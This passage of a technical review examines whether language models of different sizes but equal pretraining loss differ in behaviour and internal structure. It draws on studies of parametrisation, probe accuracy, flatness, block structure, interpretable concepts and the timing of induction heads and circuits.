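| Pretraining data | Loss on that data, both models | Average test loss, Mamba | Average test loss, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
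| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 2.75 | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 | 3.17 | 4.75 | 4.78 |

The agreement is close on two of the datasets but weaker on FineWeb-Edu, where Mamba's average test loss is 0.16 lower. A slightly smaller pair of models, also trained on FineWeb-Edu and matched at a loss of 2.98, differed by 0.18. Architecture may therefore have some effect at equal loss, but the choice of data clearly matters more.

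Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this relationship the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and assume it, without testing it again, when they draw conclusions from small models.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) accepts that models with equal pretraining loss tend to perform equally well but calls the relationship "far from absolute". In its experiments, changing the validation corpus could reverse which of two pretraining datasets looked better. This is a reason for caution when comparing models trained on different data, a case Du and colleagues had excluded. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that the pretraining loss of models trained on chemical data fell steadily with more parameters and more data, but in some settings did not predict how well they did on later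 tasks. The link between equal loss and equal performance may therefore be less dependable outside ordinary text.

### Exceptions at equal loss

Du and colleagues didn't test mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so the model's size can mean either its total number of parameters or the number active for any one token.

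*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) varied both numbers, as well as how many experts each token used. Among models with identical training loss, those that used more compute per token were more accurate on reasoning tasks. If active compute counts as size, this is an effect of size on behaviour that remains at equal loss. However, the models were trained under fixed compute budgets, and within one budget, more compute per token means fewer training tokens. Size and data may therefore both contribute to the difference.

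*Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) reports that pretraining loss is closely related to test error on tasks that include world-knowledge questions, whatever share of the parameters is inactive. Both results could be true if loss predicts performance on knowledge tasks better than on reasoning tasks. Evidence from ordinary models may therefore not carry over to mixture-of-experts models on every kind of task.

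The training method can also affect how a model behaves at a given loss, so equal loss alone doesn't guarantee equal behaviour. *Nexus* (2026) compares a new training method with a standard one at five model sizes, from 130 million to 2.3 billion parameters. The pretraining losses of the two versions differed by less than 0.01 at every size, but the Nexus models had a lower loss on nearly all the tests. At 1.2 billion parameters, the pretraining losses differed by 0.007 and the losses on MMLU by 0.086. This doesn't contradict Du and colleagues, who compared different sizes under one training method.

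### How parametrisation affects comparisons of width

The language-model families above differ in depth as well as width, and these studies compared only their outputs. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) varied only width and also examined the networks' internal vectors. Their results depend on the parametrisation, the rule for how the initial weights, the output and the learning rate scale with width.

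Suppose a network computes its output by adding up contributions from N units. At the start, the weights are random, so many contributions cancel and the sum grows only in proportion to √N. Under the standard parametrisation, the network divides the sum by √N to keep the output at a reasonable size. Training changes the contributions in a coordinated way, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. Each unit in a very wide network therefore only has to change slightly to produce the right output.

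Vyas and colleagues write this as

output = (α/√N) × sum of contributions

early change in each unit ∝ 1/(α × √N)

In the standard parametrisation, α is 1. Training therefore changes each unit a quarter as much in a network 16 times as wide. In the limit of infinite width, the units don't change, and the network fits the data using the random features it started with.

The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, sets α to 1/√N:

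| | Standard parametrisation | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Sum divided by √N | Sum divided by N |
| Learning rate in this formulation | Same at every width | Proportional to N |
| Early change in each unit | Proportional to 1/√N | Same at every width |

This matters when comparing structure, since a wide network under the standard rule may have less developed features just because its units moved less. μP keeps the amount of feature learning roughly constant as the network gets wider.

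Under the standard parametrisation, the best learning rate can also change with width. Vyas and colleagues trained transformers of different widths this way with a single learning rate, which was too high for the widest networks, and their loss stayed flat. Small networks can be at a disadvantage too. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the random training settings that Lourie and colleagues tried came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Using the same settings for every size can therefore make a tuning problem look like an effect of size.

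### Networks whose loss curves coincide

Vyas and colleagues trained image classifiers and small transformers with μP, giving all widths the same data in the same order. Beyond a certain width, the loss curves became nearly identical:

| Training data | Approximate width needed | Length of training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, 5 million small images | 128 | One pass |
| ImageNet, about 1 million photographs | 512 | Four passes, with heavily altered copies |
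| Wikitext-103, Wikipedia articles | 4,000 | One pass |

The sufficiently wide networks also made nearly the same predictions on individual test examples. Vyas and colleagues found that the score each network gave to the correct answer moved steadily towards the widest network's score as width increased. Such agreement is stronger evidence than equal accuracy, because two networks that each answer 60 percent of questions correctly might both be right on only 20 percent of the questions.

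They then compared the networks' internal representations in three ways:

- The distribution of the input values that units in a layer receive. In the image classifiers, training changed its shape in nearly the same way at every width.
- The feature kernel, a table of how similar a network's internal vectors are for each pair of inputs. The kernels became more alike as width increased.
- The attention matrices, which record how much each position in a text attends to every other. They also approached those of the widest transformer.

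Part of the evidence for the image classifiers is that CKA rises with width, but raw CKA can rise for reasons unrelated to learning. The attention matrices are more convincing in this respect because their dimensions depend on the length of the text, not on the network's width.

When the loss curves coincide, matching by loss and matching by tokens are the same test. Networks that have seen the same number of tokens have the same loss, and if the loss is still falling, networks with the same loss have seen the same number of tokens. The usual difference in training data at equal loss therefore disappears. In the earlier formula,

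change in S at equal loss = S_N − k × S_D,

k is now zero, because extra width no longer reduces the loss. Only the effect of width, S_N, remains, and for the measures that Vyas and colleagues used, it was small.

This makes the experiment unusually clean, but it can't separate the effects of loss and tokens, because a structure that depends on either one would look the same at every width. The experiment also gives little evidence about networks that are too narrow for their task, since its results are clearest where additional width has stopped helping.

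On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, the narrower networks eventually fell behind. Vyas and colleagues averaged the predictions of several narrow networks to remove random variation between runs, but even these averages were worse than a single wide network's predictions. In a simplified model, narrow networks did worse mainly because more of the task lay in directions that are learned slowly during training. This suggests that the gap is partly due to slower learning, so a narrow network may still have the capacity to do better.

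Once the loss curves separate, networks compared at equal training time no longer have equal loss, so differences in their internal vectors could come from the narrow network's higher loss. Vyas and colleagues limit their claim to a fixed training time and make no claim about wider networks that also train for longer.

### Equal behaviour and equal structure

Networks with very different internal structure can behave identically. For example, a network might have 100 units in its hidden layer, of which three are specialised. Copying every unit and halving all the outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged for every input, but the network then has 200 units, of which six are specialised. Instead adding 100 units whose outgoing weights are zero also leaves the output unchanged, but reduces the share of specialised units from 3 to 1.5 percent.

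The results of Xia and colleagues and Du and colleagues therefore can't rule out a size effect on structure, however closely the curves overlap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that different architectures trained on the same data may learn very similar representations, but they leave the question open. If two networks give different predictions for the same input, however, their computations must differ somewhere. OPT models at equal perplexity give different predictions on texts to which small models assign higher probability than large ones do. This is evidence that the models differ internally, although it doesn't show which structures differ.

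Vyas and colleagues provide direct evidence about structure, but they measure whole layers and attention patterns, not individual features or circuits. For example, rotating all of a layer's vectors doesn't change its feature kernel, but it can turn a unit that responds only to dates into one that responds to a mixture of things. Two networks with the same kernel can therefore have different numbers of specialised units. Vyas and colleagues suggest that infinite-width theory might help explain induction heads, but they didn't count these heads. They also kept the number of attention heads fixed and made each head wider, whereas developers often add heads when they build a larger model, so we can't tell from their results whether the number of specialised heads would stay the same as the total grows.

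## Evidence that size still matters at equal loss

The studies of OPT, Pythia and similar families compared the predictions of networks of different sizes. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, also examined the internal vectors behind the predictions. They found that larger networks had more useful vectors than smaller ones with almost the same loss.

Liu and colleagues mainly used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's internal vectors while the network's weights stay fixed. A probe does well only if the vectors already represent the property in a simple way, so its accuracy measures their structure. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned some networks, which changes the vectors.

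### Artificial data with a known floor

The networks learned masked language modelling, in which one word of a sentence is hidden and the network predicts it from the words on both sides. Liu and colleagues generated the sentences in three ways:

- **A probabilistic grammar** builds each sentence as a tree. It starts from one symbol and repeatedly replaces symbols with pairs of others, according to fixed probabilities, until only words remain. There are 50 symbols and 200 words. Three probe tasks, called A, B and C, ask which symbol produced a stretch of 32, 16 or 8 words.
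- **A hidden Markov model** moves through a chain of 100 possible hidden states and emits one of 200 words at each step. The probe has to name the state at the sixth or tenth position.
- **A small OPT model** with 125 million parameters writes text using only its 2,000 most frequent tokens. The tasks come from ordinary language tests. One of them, QNLI, asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

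In each case the researchers know the process that wrote the text, so they can calculate the probability of any complete sentence. That gives the true probability of a hidden word:

true probability of a word = probability of the sentence with that word / sum of the probabilities with every possible word

Suppose only two words fit a gap, and the sentences they complete have probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001. The true probabilities of the words are then 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy at that gap is 0.56 nats. Averaging the entropy over many gaps gives the entropy floor, which is the lowest possible loss. All networks whose predictions equal the true probabilities have this same loss, and Liu and colleagues call this state the saturation regime.

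Knowing the true probabilities also makes the losses more precise. Liu and colleagues used these probabilities to calculate the KL divergence directly on a million sentences, then added the entropy. This removes the noise from which word happened to fill each gap.

### Larger networks at almost the same loss

For the grammar and the OPT text, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 2 million to 730 million parameters. For the hidden Markov model they used LSTMs, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time. As the networks grew, their losses approached the floor and then hardly changed. Probe accuracy kept rising:

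| Data | Entropy floor | Probe task | Gain from size at almost equal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3.196 nats | Task B | 6.9 points |
| Hidden Markov model | 3.758 nats | Tenth state | 4.5 points |
| OPT text | 1.865 nats | QNLI | 2.0 points |

A wider network might improve the probe's results simply by giving it more numbers to work with. The probe's input joined the vectors of all the words in a sentence, so it was 24 times as long for the widest transformer as for the narrowest. Liu and colleagues checked this by randomly projecting every input down to 512 dimensions. This did not affect the results, so the gain probably isn't an artefact of vector length.

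Depth and width grew together, from 1 layer of width 64 in the smallest transformer to 24 layers of width 1,536 in the largest, so the effect can't be attributed to width alone.

Training time may also explain part of the apparent effect of size. Within a single run, probe accuracy rose even after the loss had levelled off, both for a 41-million-parameter network on the grammar and for a 235-million-parameter network on the OPT text. Larger networks usually reach a given loss in fewer steps. If they also level off earlier, they spend more of the run at constant loss while accuracy is still rising, and that extra time would account for some of the difference between sizes. Comparing networks the same number of steps after each one levelled off would help to separate the effects of size and training time.

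### Equal loss without equal vectors

Liu and colleagues then tried to produce bad vectors without changing the loss or the architecture. They trained a 235-million-parameter transformer on the grammar with an added adversarial objective. They fitted a probe on one set of labelled examples, then adjusted the network to make the probe do worse on another set, while still training the network to predict hidden words.

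The researchers also considered a lookup table, a hypothetical network whose internal vector for each word is the list of true probabilities. A large enough transformer could implement it, but they didn't have to build one because they could calculate the vectors and fit a probe to them.

| Network | Loss | Loss above the floor | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 0.008 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
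| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 0.010 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 0 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

Both networks are so close to the minimum loss that a difference of 0.002 nats gives the adversarial network a quarter more reducible loss than the ordinary one. But reducible loss can't be what determines probe accuracy, because the lookup table has none and its vectors are the worst of the three. On task B, the adversarial network did worse than an ordinary network with only 9 million parameters.

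The lookup table and an ordinary network in the saturation regime would give the same predictions for every sentence, yet their internal vectors differ enough to change a probe's accuracy by almost 19 points on task A. This shows more clearly than the gains from size do that the loss leaves much of the internal structure undetermined, because the number of parameters doesn't change. It doesn't explain why ordinary training tends to find the more useful vectors, or why it does so more successfully in larger networks.

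### How training drifts towards flat solutions

Liu and colleagues propose an explanation that starts with the noise in training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training method, computes each update from the gradient of the loss on a small random batch. When the data has nonzero entropy, this gradient keeps fluctuating even after the network's predictions are perfect.

Suppose a hidden word is A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and one adjustable score sets the probability that the network gives to A. At the optimum, that probability is 0.8. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score is then −0.2 whenever the word is A and +0.8 whenever it is B. The average is zero, so the score has no reason to move in either direction, but individual updates still push it back and forth. The variance of the gradient is

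0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

The curvature of the loss at the optimum (its second derivative) is 0.8 × 0.2, which is also 0.16. With many weights, the covariance matrix of the gradient noise likewise equals the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) wherever the predictions are exactly right. The noise therefore moves the weights most in directions where the loss curves most, and not at all in directions where the loss stays constant.

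A network with many more weights than it needs has many perfect solutions. Liu and colleagues assume that these form a smooth, connected surface. A simplified picture is a valley with a level floor, unlike the sloping river valley that Wen and colleagues used to explain learning-rate decay. Let s be the position along the floor, x the distance from it, and h(s) the curvature of the sides at that point. The loss above the minimum is then

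½ × h(s) × x².

Noise keeps knocking the weights off the floor, and the curvature keeps pulling them back. A sharper valley has stronger noise but also a stronger pull, and for a small learning rate η the two cancel. The average of x² settles at about η/2 at any sharpness. While the weights are off the floor, they can reduce the loss by moving along the valley to where the sides are less steep. Averaged over the noise, each update therefore changes s by

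−η² × h′(s) / 4,

where h′(s) is the rate at which the sides get steeper along the valley. The weights slowly drift towards the flattest part of the floor, although the loss on the floor is the same everywhere.

Liu and colleagues prove the general version for SGD with fresh data at each step. The trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, takes the place of h. In the limit of a small learning rate η, the weights move along the surface of perfect solutions in the direction that reduces the trace fastest, and it takes on the order of 1/η² steps for them to move appreciably. At a learning rate of 0.001, that is on the order of a million steps. Larger batches slow the drift further because they average out more of the noise. Whether the drift matters in a much shorter run depends on how quickly the trace changes along the surface.

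The proof covers SGD, but the main experiments used AdamW, which rescales the gradients, so Liu and colleagues also ran experiments with SGD. After the loss levelled off, the trace continued to fall, and probe accuracy rose by 1.6 points on the grammar and 4.0 points on the hidden Markov model.

### Why flat solutions might have better features

Nothing so far explains why a flatter solution should have more useful vectors. Liu and colleagues prove a connection for one very simple language, whose sentences consist of equal numbers of left and right brackets. The network, a single-layer transformer, has to recover one hidden bracket. One way is to count the visible brackets. If there is one more left bracket than right, the hidden one must be a right bracket. Two units are enough for this, one for each sign of the difference. Another way is to combine many random features so that they happen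 to give the right answer for every valid sentence.

Both solutions have the minimum loss, but they differ in flatness. In the counting solution, only one of the two units is active for any input. In the random-features solution, many units are active at once, and their positive and negative contributions partly cancel, which increases the trace. Liu and colleagues prove that the flattest solutions avoid this cancellation.

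They then test the vectors on a new task, counting the surplus of one kind of bracket in random strings that need not be valid sentences. When only the output weights are refitted to n labelled strings, the flattest solution has zero error on new strings with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which is over 99.9 percent for ten examples. The theorem assumes the flattest solution and doesn't prove that training finds it. It still gives a concrete case in which two networks have the same loss, but one has a counter and the other has something close to a memorised table.

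### Why a larger network can be flatter

Size matters to the argument because a small network can be copied into a larger one without changing its predictions, as in the earlier example of duplicated units. For transformers, Liu and colleagues also duplicate the attention heads and set the output of any additional layers to zero. Copying also leaves the trace unchanged in a plain layered network, and for most of the weights in a transformer. The large network therefore has every solution available to the small one, along with many others, so its flattest solution must be at least as flat as the small network's.

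The same copying lets researchers compare flatness across sizes. Liu and colleagues treated each trained network as if they had copied it into a network of width 1,920, a multiple of all the widths they used. Among the grammar networks with almost equal loss, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as size increased, while probe accuracy rose from 40.4 to 50.5 percent.

These figures fit the explanation but don't establish it. The copying argument concerns which solutions exist, and training might not reach the flattest of them. The correlation is also weak evidence of a cause, because anything else that changes steadily with size would correlate with probe accuracy too. The adversarial network is a better test because it was the same size as the ordinary network. On task C, its trace was 19.3 instead of 8.0, and its probe accuracy was 50.2 percent instead of 55.7. But it was trained directly against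 the probe, so the sharper solution may be a side effect of that training rather than the reason for the lower accuracy.

### Later tests of the flatness explanation

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, show that a correlation across sizes can be misleading. They measured the flatness of nine published models before any fine-tuning and graded the models on four business tasks. Flatter models did much better, with a rank correlation of −0.90 between trace per parameter and quality. But trace per parameter was even more strongly correlated with size, at −0.95, and removing the effect of size reduced its correlation with quality to about −0.15. The researchers don't treat these unadapted models as well fitted to the tasks, so the trace is only a rough measure of curvature here.

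O'Neill and colleagues held size fixed in their main test. They fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, under many learning rates and batch sizes, updating either all the weights or a small added set. The two models and two update methods gave four groups, with 224 runs in total. Within each group, runs with lower loss tended to produce answers that were graded higher, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. Flatness predicted the grades less well in every group, and in one group the sign of its correlation was reversed. They conclude that flatness does not reliably rank models at matched loss.

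However, this analysis pooled runs with different losses. When O'Neill and colleagues compared only pairs of runs within 0.01 nats of each other, the flatter run scored higher in 57 to 77 percent of pairs, depending on the group. The 77 percent figure comes from 17 of 22 pairs. If the pairs were independent, a result at least that high would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. But it is the highest of four groups, and pairs that share a run aren't independent. Flatness may have a small effect on these tasks, but the evidence is weak.

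The result counts against using flatness as a general guide for choosing between fine-tuning runs, but it doesn't contradict the original claim, as O'Neill and colleagues point out. Liu and colleagues matched networks on their pretraining loss and then tested them on something else. O'Neill and colleagues compared fine-tuning runs from the same starting model and graded them on the task they had been fine-tuned for. When they instead tested how well models still followed general instructions after several passes over the fine-tuning data, flatter models did slightly better at equal loss (a partial correlation of −0.19), although sharper models scored higher on the fine-tuned task.

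*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* provides a closer test, because it also uses masked prediction, linear probes and transformers of similar shapes. It followed a network with 4.9 million parameters through four passes over a large collection of molecules written as text. The trace fell almost steadily, but probe results tended to get worse. On 26 of 36 tasks, a lower pretraining loss went with a worse probe result. The study didn't compare networks at equal loss, and the loss was still falling, so it doesn't test what happens at the loss floor. It shows that flatter networks needn't have more useful vectors, and that longer training can make vectors worse as well as better.

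 The differences between networks at the floor are well supported on artificial data, while flatness remains a plausible but unconfirmed reason for them.

### Why test scores can still follow loss

These results seem to conflict with the finding of Du and colleagues and Xia and colleagues that test scores follow loss whatever the size of the model. Much of this apparent conflict arises because the tests measure different things. Prompting tests a model through its output probabilities, so two networks that give the same probabilities for every text must get the same score, however different their internal vectors are. Probing and fine-tuning use those vectors and replace the original output layer, so they can reveal differences that prompting can't. The lookup table is the extreme case, since it would match a saturated transformer on any prompt drawn from the training distribution.

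Models with equal average loss can still assign different probabilities to the same text. Liu and colleagues cite work by Xie and others in which larger models learned better from examples in a prompt than smaller models with similar perplexity. A prompt made of several solved examples is unlike most training text, so the models may assign it different probabilities.

Differences between models are also easier to see at the loss floor, because the loss no longer varies there. Large language models are far from that floor, and their scores can change by tens of points as the loss falls, so an effect of 2 points at equal loss would be hard to see.

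The two situations also differ in how much training each network gets. Away from the floor, the small network trains longer to reach the same loss, which could offset the large network's advantage if longer training improves the vectors. At the floor, the large network can train just as long and still have equal loss, so this offset can disappear. Fitting probes to unsaturated checkpoints at equal loss, and recording their token counts, would test this directly.

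### Block structure in image classifiers

Probe accuracy shows how easily a classifier can read one property, but not how a network organises its layers. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) used CKA to compare every pair of layers within an image classifier. Wide or deep networks had what they call block structure, a long run of consecutive layers with nearly identical representations. Small networks trained on the same images didn't have it.

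The block appeared because a single principal component held most of the variance in its layers, and the network passed this component on from layer to layer. When Nguyen and colleagues removed it from the vectors, the block almost vanished. Probes improved little from one layer to the next inside the block, and deleting some of its layers hardly reduced accuracy. Networks trained from different random starting weights all had a block, but the representations in it differed between networks.

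Such a block also affects other measures of structure. If one direction holds 80 percent of the variance, the participation ratio can't exceed 1/0.8², or about 1.6, however wide the network is. A larger network can therefore have a lower effective rank than a smaller one.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the block arises when a network is large relative to its training data, rather than large in absolute terms. When they kept the architecture the same and reduced the number of training images, narrower networks developed a block as well.

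The networks were not compared at equal loss, so the block might depend on how closely a network fits its training images instead of on its size. A network that is large for its data can fit those images more closely. Low loss on new images is a less likely cause, because the block appeared in networks trained on fewer images, which normally makes them worse on new ones. To separate size from fit, a researcher could save checkpoints of wide and narrow networks throughout training and match them on training loss. If the block appears in both, a close fit is enough to explain it. If it appears only in the wide network, size has an effect of its own. The researcher would have to match held-out loss separately, because the networks went through the same images 300 times and their training loss and held-out loss could differ.

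One part of the study did compare networks of similar accuracy. Those with different shapes had similar representations in corresponding layers, except inside the blocks. However, accuracy is only a rough substitute for loss.

### Concepts in interpretable language models

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, measured structure that they had built into the network. Before the output layer, their models express the internal vector as a sum of labelled concepts, additional concepts that the model learns without labels, and a remainder. The list of labelled concepts has more than 33,000 entries and is the same for every model size. They trained models at four levels of compute, with four to six sizes at each level, and tracked four measures:

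| Measure | What it captures | Improves mainly with |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | How accurately the model detects labelled concepts in a text | Parameters |
| Independence loss | How much the labelled and unlabelled concepts overlap | Parameters |
| Concept contribution | How much of each prediction comes from concepts instead of the remainder | Both |
| Concept alignment | Whether a concept's direction favours words that fit its label | Tokens |

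To separate size from data, Madsen and colleagues fitted each measure as a function of both parameters and tokens. This explained 62 to 94 percent of the variation between checkpoints, compared with 49 to 75 percent for compute alone. At a fixed compute budget, the models that detect concepts best are not the ones whose concepts align best with their labels, so "interpretability improves with scale" is too simple a summary.

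Madsen and colleagues compared models at equal compute, not at equal loss, but their contours suggest what a comparison at equal loss would find. The contours for concept loss and independence loss are nearly vertical, so at equal loss, larger models should do better on these two measures, while smaller models should have better concept alignment.

Their design allows this to be checked without much more training. At each level of compute, the prediction loss is lowest at an intermediate model size and rises on either side. If the best size is 300 million parameters, the fitted curve gives models with 150 and 600 million parameters the same loss, although the larger one has trained on about a quarter as much text. Comparing concept measures within such pairs would match both loss and compute, and each checkpoint already has its own learning-rate decay.

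Even then, an advantage for larger models could come partly from the measurement. The concept detector identifies 33,000 concepts from the model's internal vector, which is longer in wider models. The detector and the other concept parts also make up about 89 percent of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter core, but about 4 percent at 8 billion. Fitting detectors to vectors projected to the same number of dimensions would show how much of the advantage remains.

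Results from the largest model, Steerling-8B, are another reason to measure these properties separately from the loss. In the last third of pretraining, its prediction loss was roughly constant, but its independence loss rose sharply, meaning that its labelled and unlabelled concepts had become more entangled. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to two training schedules, which by then hid more of the input and gave the model fewer correct concept labels.

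## Structure that follows the amount of training data

A smaller network needs to train on more text than a larger one to reach the same loss, so it should have more of any structure that depends mainly on the amount of training text. The concept alignment that Madsen and colleagues measured may be one example. Induction heads are a better-documented example, and they also make loss matching harder because they form so abruptly.

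### How an induction head works

Suppose a story mentions "Zelda Quist" once and, a page later, "Zelda" again. General knowledge of English doesn't help a network predict the next word, but the earlier page does. An induction head finds the earlier "Zelda", sees what came after it, and raises the probability of "Quist". Researchers write the pattern as

[A][B] … [A] → [B].

The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens, so the head isn't using a memorised table of word pairs. It takes two attention heads in different layers:

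1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds information to each position about the token just before it. The vector at "Quist" now records that "Zelda" preceded it.
2. At the second "Zelda", the induction head in a later layer searches for positions that record "Zelda" as the preceding token. It finds "Quist", attends to it, and copies it into the prediction.

An induction head uses the output of a head in an earlier layer, so induction heads don't form in ordinary one-layer transformers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation by changing the architecture so that a single head could search for earlier positions by the token that preceded them. One-layer networks, which otherwise hardly improve at using earlier text, then did improve, and two-layer networks improved sooner than usual.

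Researchers detect induction heads by showing the network a random sequence twice. The prefix-matching score is the average share of a head's attention that goes to the token an induction head would copy, so a perfect induction head scores 1.

### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, with one run each. The small models had one to six layers and trained on about 10 billion tokens, with a snapshot every 50 million tokens. The main family had six sizes, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. It had only about 15 snapshots per network, at intervals that roughly doubled.

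In networks with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a narrow window of training, generally at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, but at 1 to 3 billion in the small networks. During this window, the networks also became much better at using context. Before it, they predicted the 500th token of a text less than 0.15 nats better than the 50th. Afterwards, the gap stayed near 0.4 nats for the rest of training at every size. The change is large enough to cause a visible bump in the loss curve, where the loss falls faster than just before or after.

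*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) provides more direct evidence that the heads cause the drop in loss, though only for a small artificial task. The study describes its network with 19 numbers, three of which together form an induction head. Training only those three produced nearly the same dynamics, and the head formed slightly sooner. The evidence for large language models is correlational. Olsson and colleagues point out that a network might learn many ways to combine heads across layers at this stage, of which induction is only one.

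The timing is also less precise for large networks than for small ones. In the main family, one snapshot falls at 2.15 billion tokens and the next at about 4.3 billion or later, so heads that formed at 2.2 billion tokens in one network and 4.2 billion in another would seem to have formed at the same time.

### The same token count means different losses

Suppose induction heads form at 3 billion tokens in a network with 100 million parameters and in one with 1 billion. The refitted scaling law from the earlier worked example predicts these losses, leaving out the bump:

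| Tokens | Loss, 100 million parameters | Loss, 1 billion parameters | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3.53 | 3.09 | Not yet formed |
| 3 billion | 3.33 | 2.89 | Forming |
| 8.5 billion | 3.10 | 2.66 | Formed |

Both networks form induction heads after the same amount of text. But matching them at a loss of about 3.1 nats compares the small network at 8.5 billion tokens, when it has the heads, with the large one at 1.5 billion, when it does not. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that large networks are worse at forming induction heads. The same problem arises at any matched loss between 2.89 and 3.33 nats. Outside that range the apparent effect of size disappears, because neither network has the heads at higher losses and both have them at lower losses.

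A structure that forms gradually would cause a milder version of the problem, because the two networks would differ only in degree. One that forms abruptly also requires the losses to be matched much more closely. By the same formula, the small network's loss falls by 0.17 nats between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. If its best prefix-matching score rises from 0.05 to 0.90 over that interval, the score changes by about 5 per nat of loss, so a mismatch of 0.02 nats changes it by about 0.1.

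Interpolating between a checkpoint before the change and one after it gives a half-formed head, which the network may have had only briefly or at a different loss. It's better to record when the rise begins and compare the number of tokens and the loss at that point across network sizes.

Induction heads probably lower the loss themselves, which further complicates the comparison. In the matched pair at 3.1 nats, part of the small network's performance comes from copying earlier text, so the large one must be better at something else. The researcher can check this by measuring the loss separately on tokens that complete a repeated pair, such as the second "Quist". If the large network is much worse on those tokens but better on the rest, induction heads have probably formed in the small network but not yet in the large one.

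### Predicting when the heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tested the role of size more directly. They trained GPT-2-style networks with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on 1 billion tokens, saving 30 checkpoints from each. They varied the batch size B, measured in sequences per update, and the context length C, in tokens per sequence. They also included six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each network, they fitted three straight segments to the best head's prefix-matching score over time and took the end of the first, flat segment as the point where induction heads emerge.

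Across 35 networks, this formula predicted the number of tokens at emergence:

tokens at emergence = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

The predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986. Adding model size didn't improve the prediction (p = 0.966). A high p-value alone is weak evidence that size has no effect, but the confidence interval is also narrow, implying that a network ten times as large needs between 26 percent fewer and 33 percent more tokens to form the heads. If the heads instead formed at a fixed loss, the larger network in the example above would reach that loss after 0.8 billion tokens instead of 3 billion, or 73 percent fewer. This is strong evidence against loss as the trigger. However, the evidence is weaker for large networks, because every network above 350 million parameters came from Pythia, which used one batch size and one context length.

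The formula also shows that the number of tokens needed for the heads to form depends on the batch size. With a context of 1,024 tokens, it predicts that they form after about 46 million tokens at a batch size of 16 and about 407 million at a batch size of 512. The larger batch needs fewer updates, about 780 instead of 2,800, but each update uses 32 times as much text. Developers often use larger batches for larger models. If a developer quadruples the batch size along with the model size, the heads should form after about 2.4 times as many tokens, which could be mistaken for an effect of model size.

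The content of the text also matters. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from the statistics of natural word pairs, controlling how often a token recurs and how reliably the same token follows it again. They trained a network with 50 million parameters on each version. When 10 percent of tokens were recurrences, induction heads formed if the same token followed again at least 30 percent of the time, but not if it did so 10 or 20 percent of the time. Network size can't explain this difference, because it was the same in every case. The total number of tokens may therefore be a proxy for something more specific, such as how many useful repetitions the network has processed.

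### What stays constant across the Pythia models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied whole circuits, not just induction heads. They used the Pythia models, each of which has 154 checkpoints over 300 billion tokens of training. All sizes were trained on the same text with the same batch size, so neither can explain a difference between sizes.

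They studied four simple tasks. One is to complete sentences such as "After Ann and Tom left the shop, Ann handed a coat to", where the answer is "Tom". For models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they searched each checkpoint for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance on the task. For larger models, with up to 12 billion parameters, they measured only performance.

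In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name into the answer, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, while performance on the name task was rising or just before. The same components must therefore have formed at different losses in different models.

Models of different sizes and training stages also solved the name task in much the same way. Tigges and colleagues worked out the steps used by the finished 160-million-parameter model, then measured how well each step accounted for performance at other checkpoints and sizes. The scores were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that produce the answer. The main difference was that the smallest model didn't use one type of head that the others did.

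The individual heads changed much more. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at 30 billion, while performance held steady. Circuits in larger models also had more components. The correlation between model size and circuit size, measured as a raw count of components rather than a share of the total, ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task.

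Model size also affected timing. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the name task, and the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned it more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion. A reasonable reading is that a model needs some minimum size to form a circuit, and that above this minimum the amount of training text mostly determines when the circuit forms. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn patterns in order of how often they occur in the text, which would explain why models trained on the same text learn them at similar times. But they studied only easy tasks in one family of models, and harder tasks may depend more on size.

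### Different timing at a similar size

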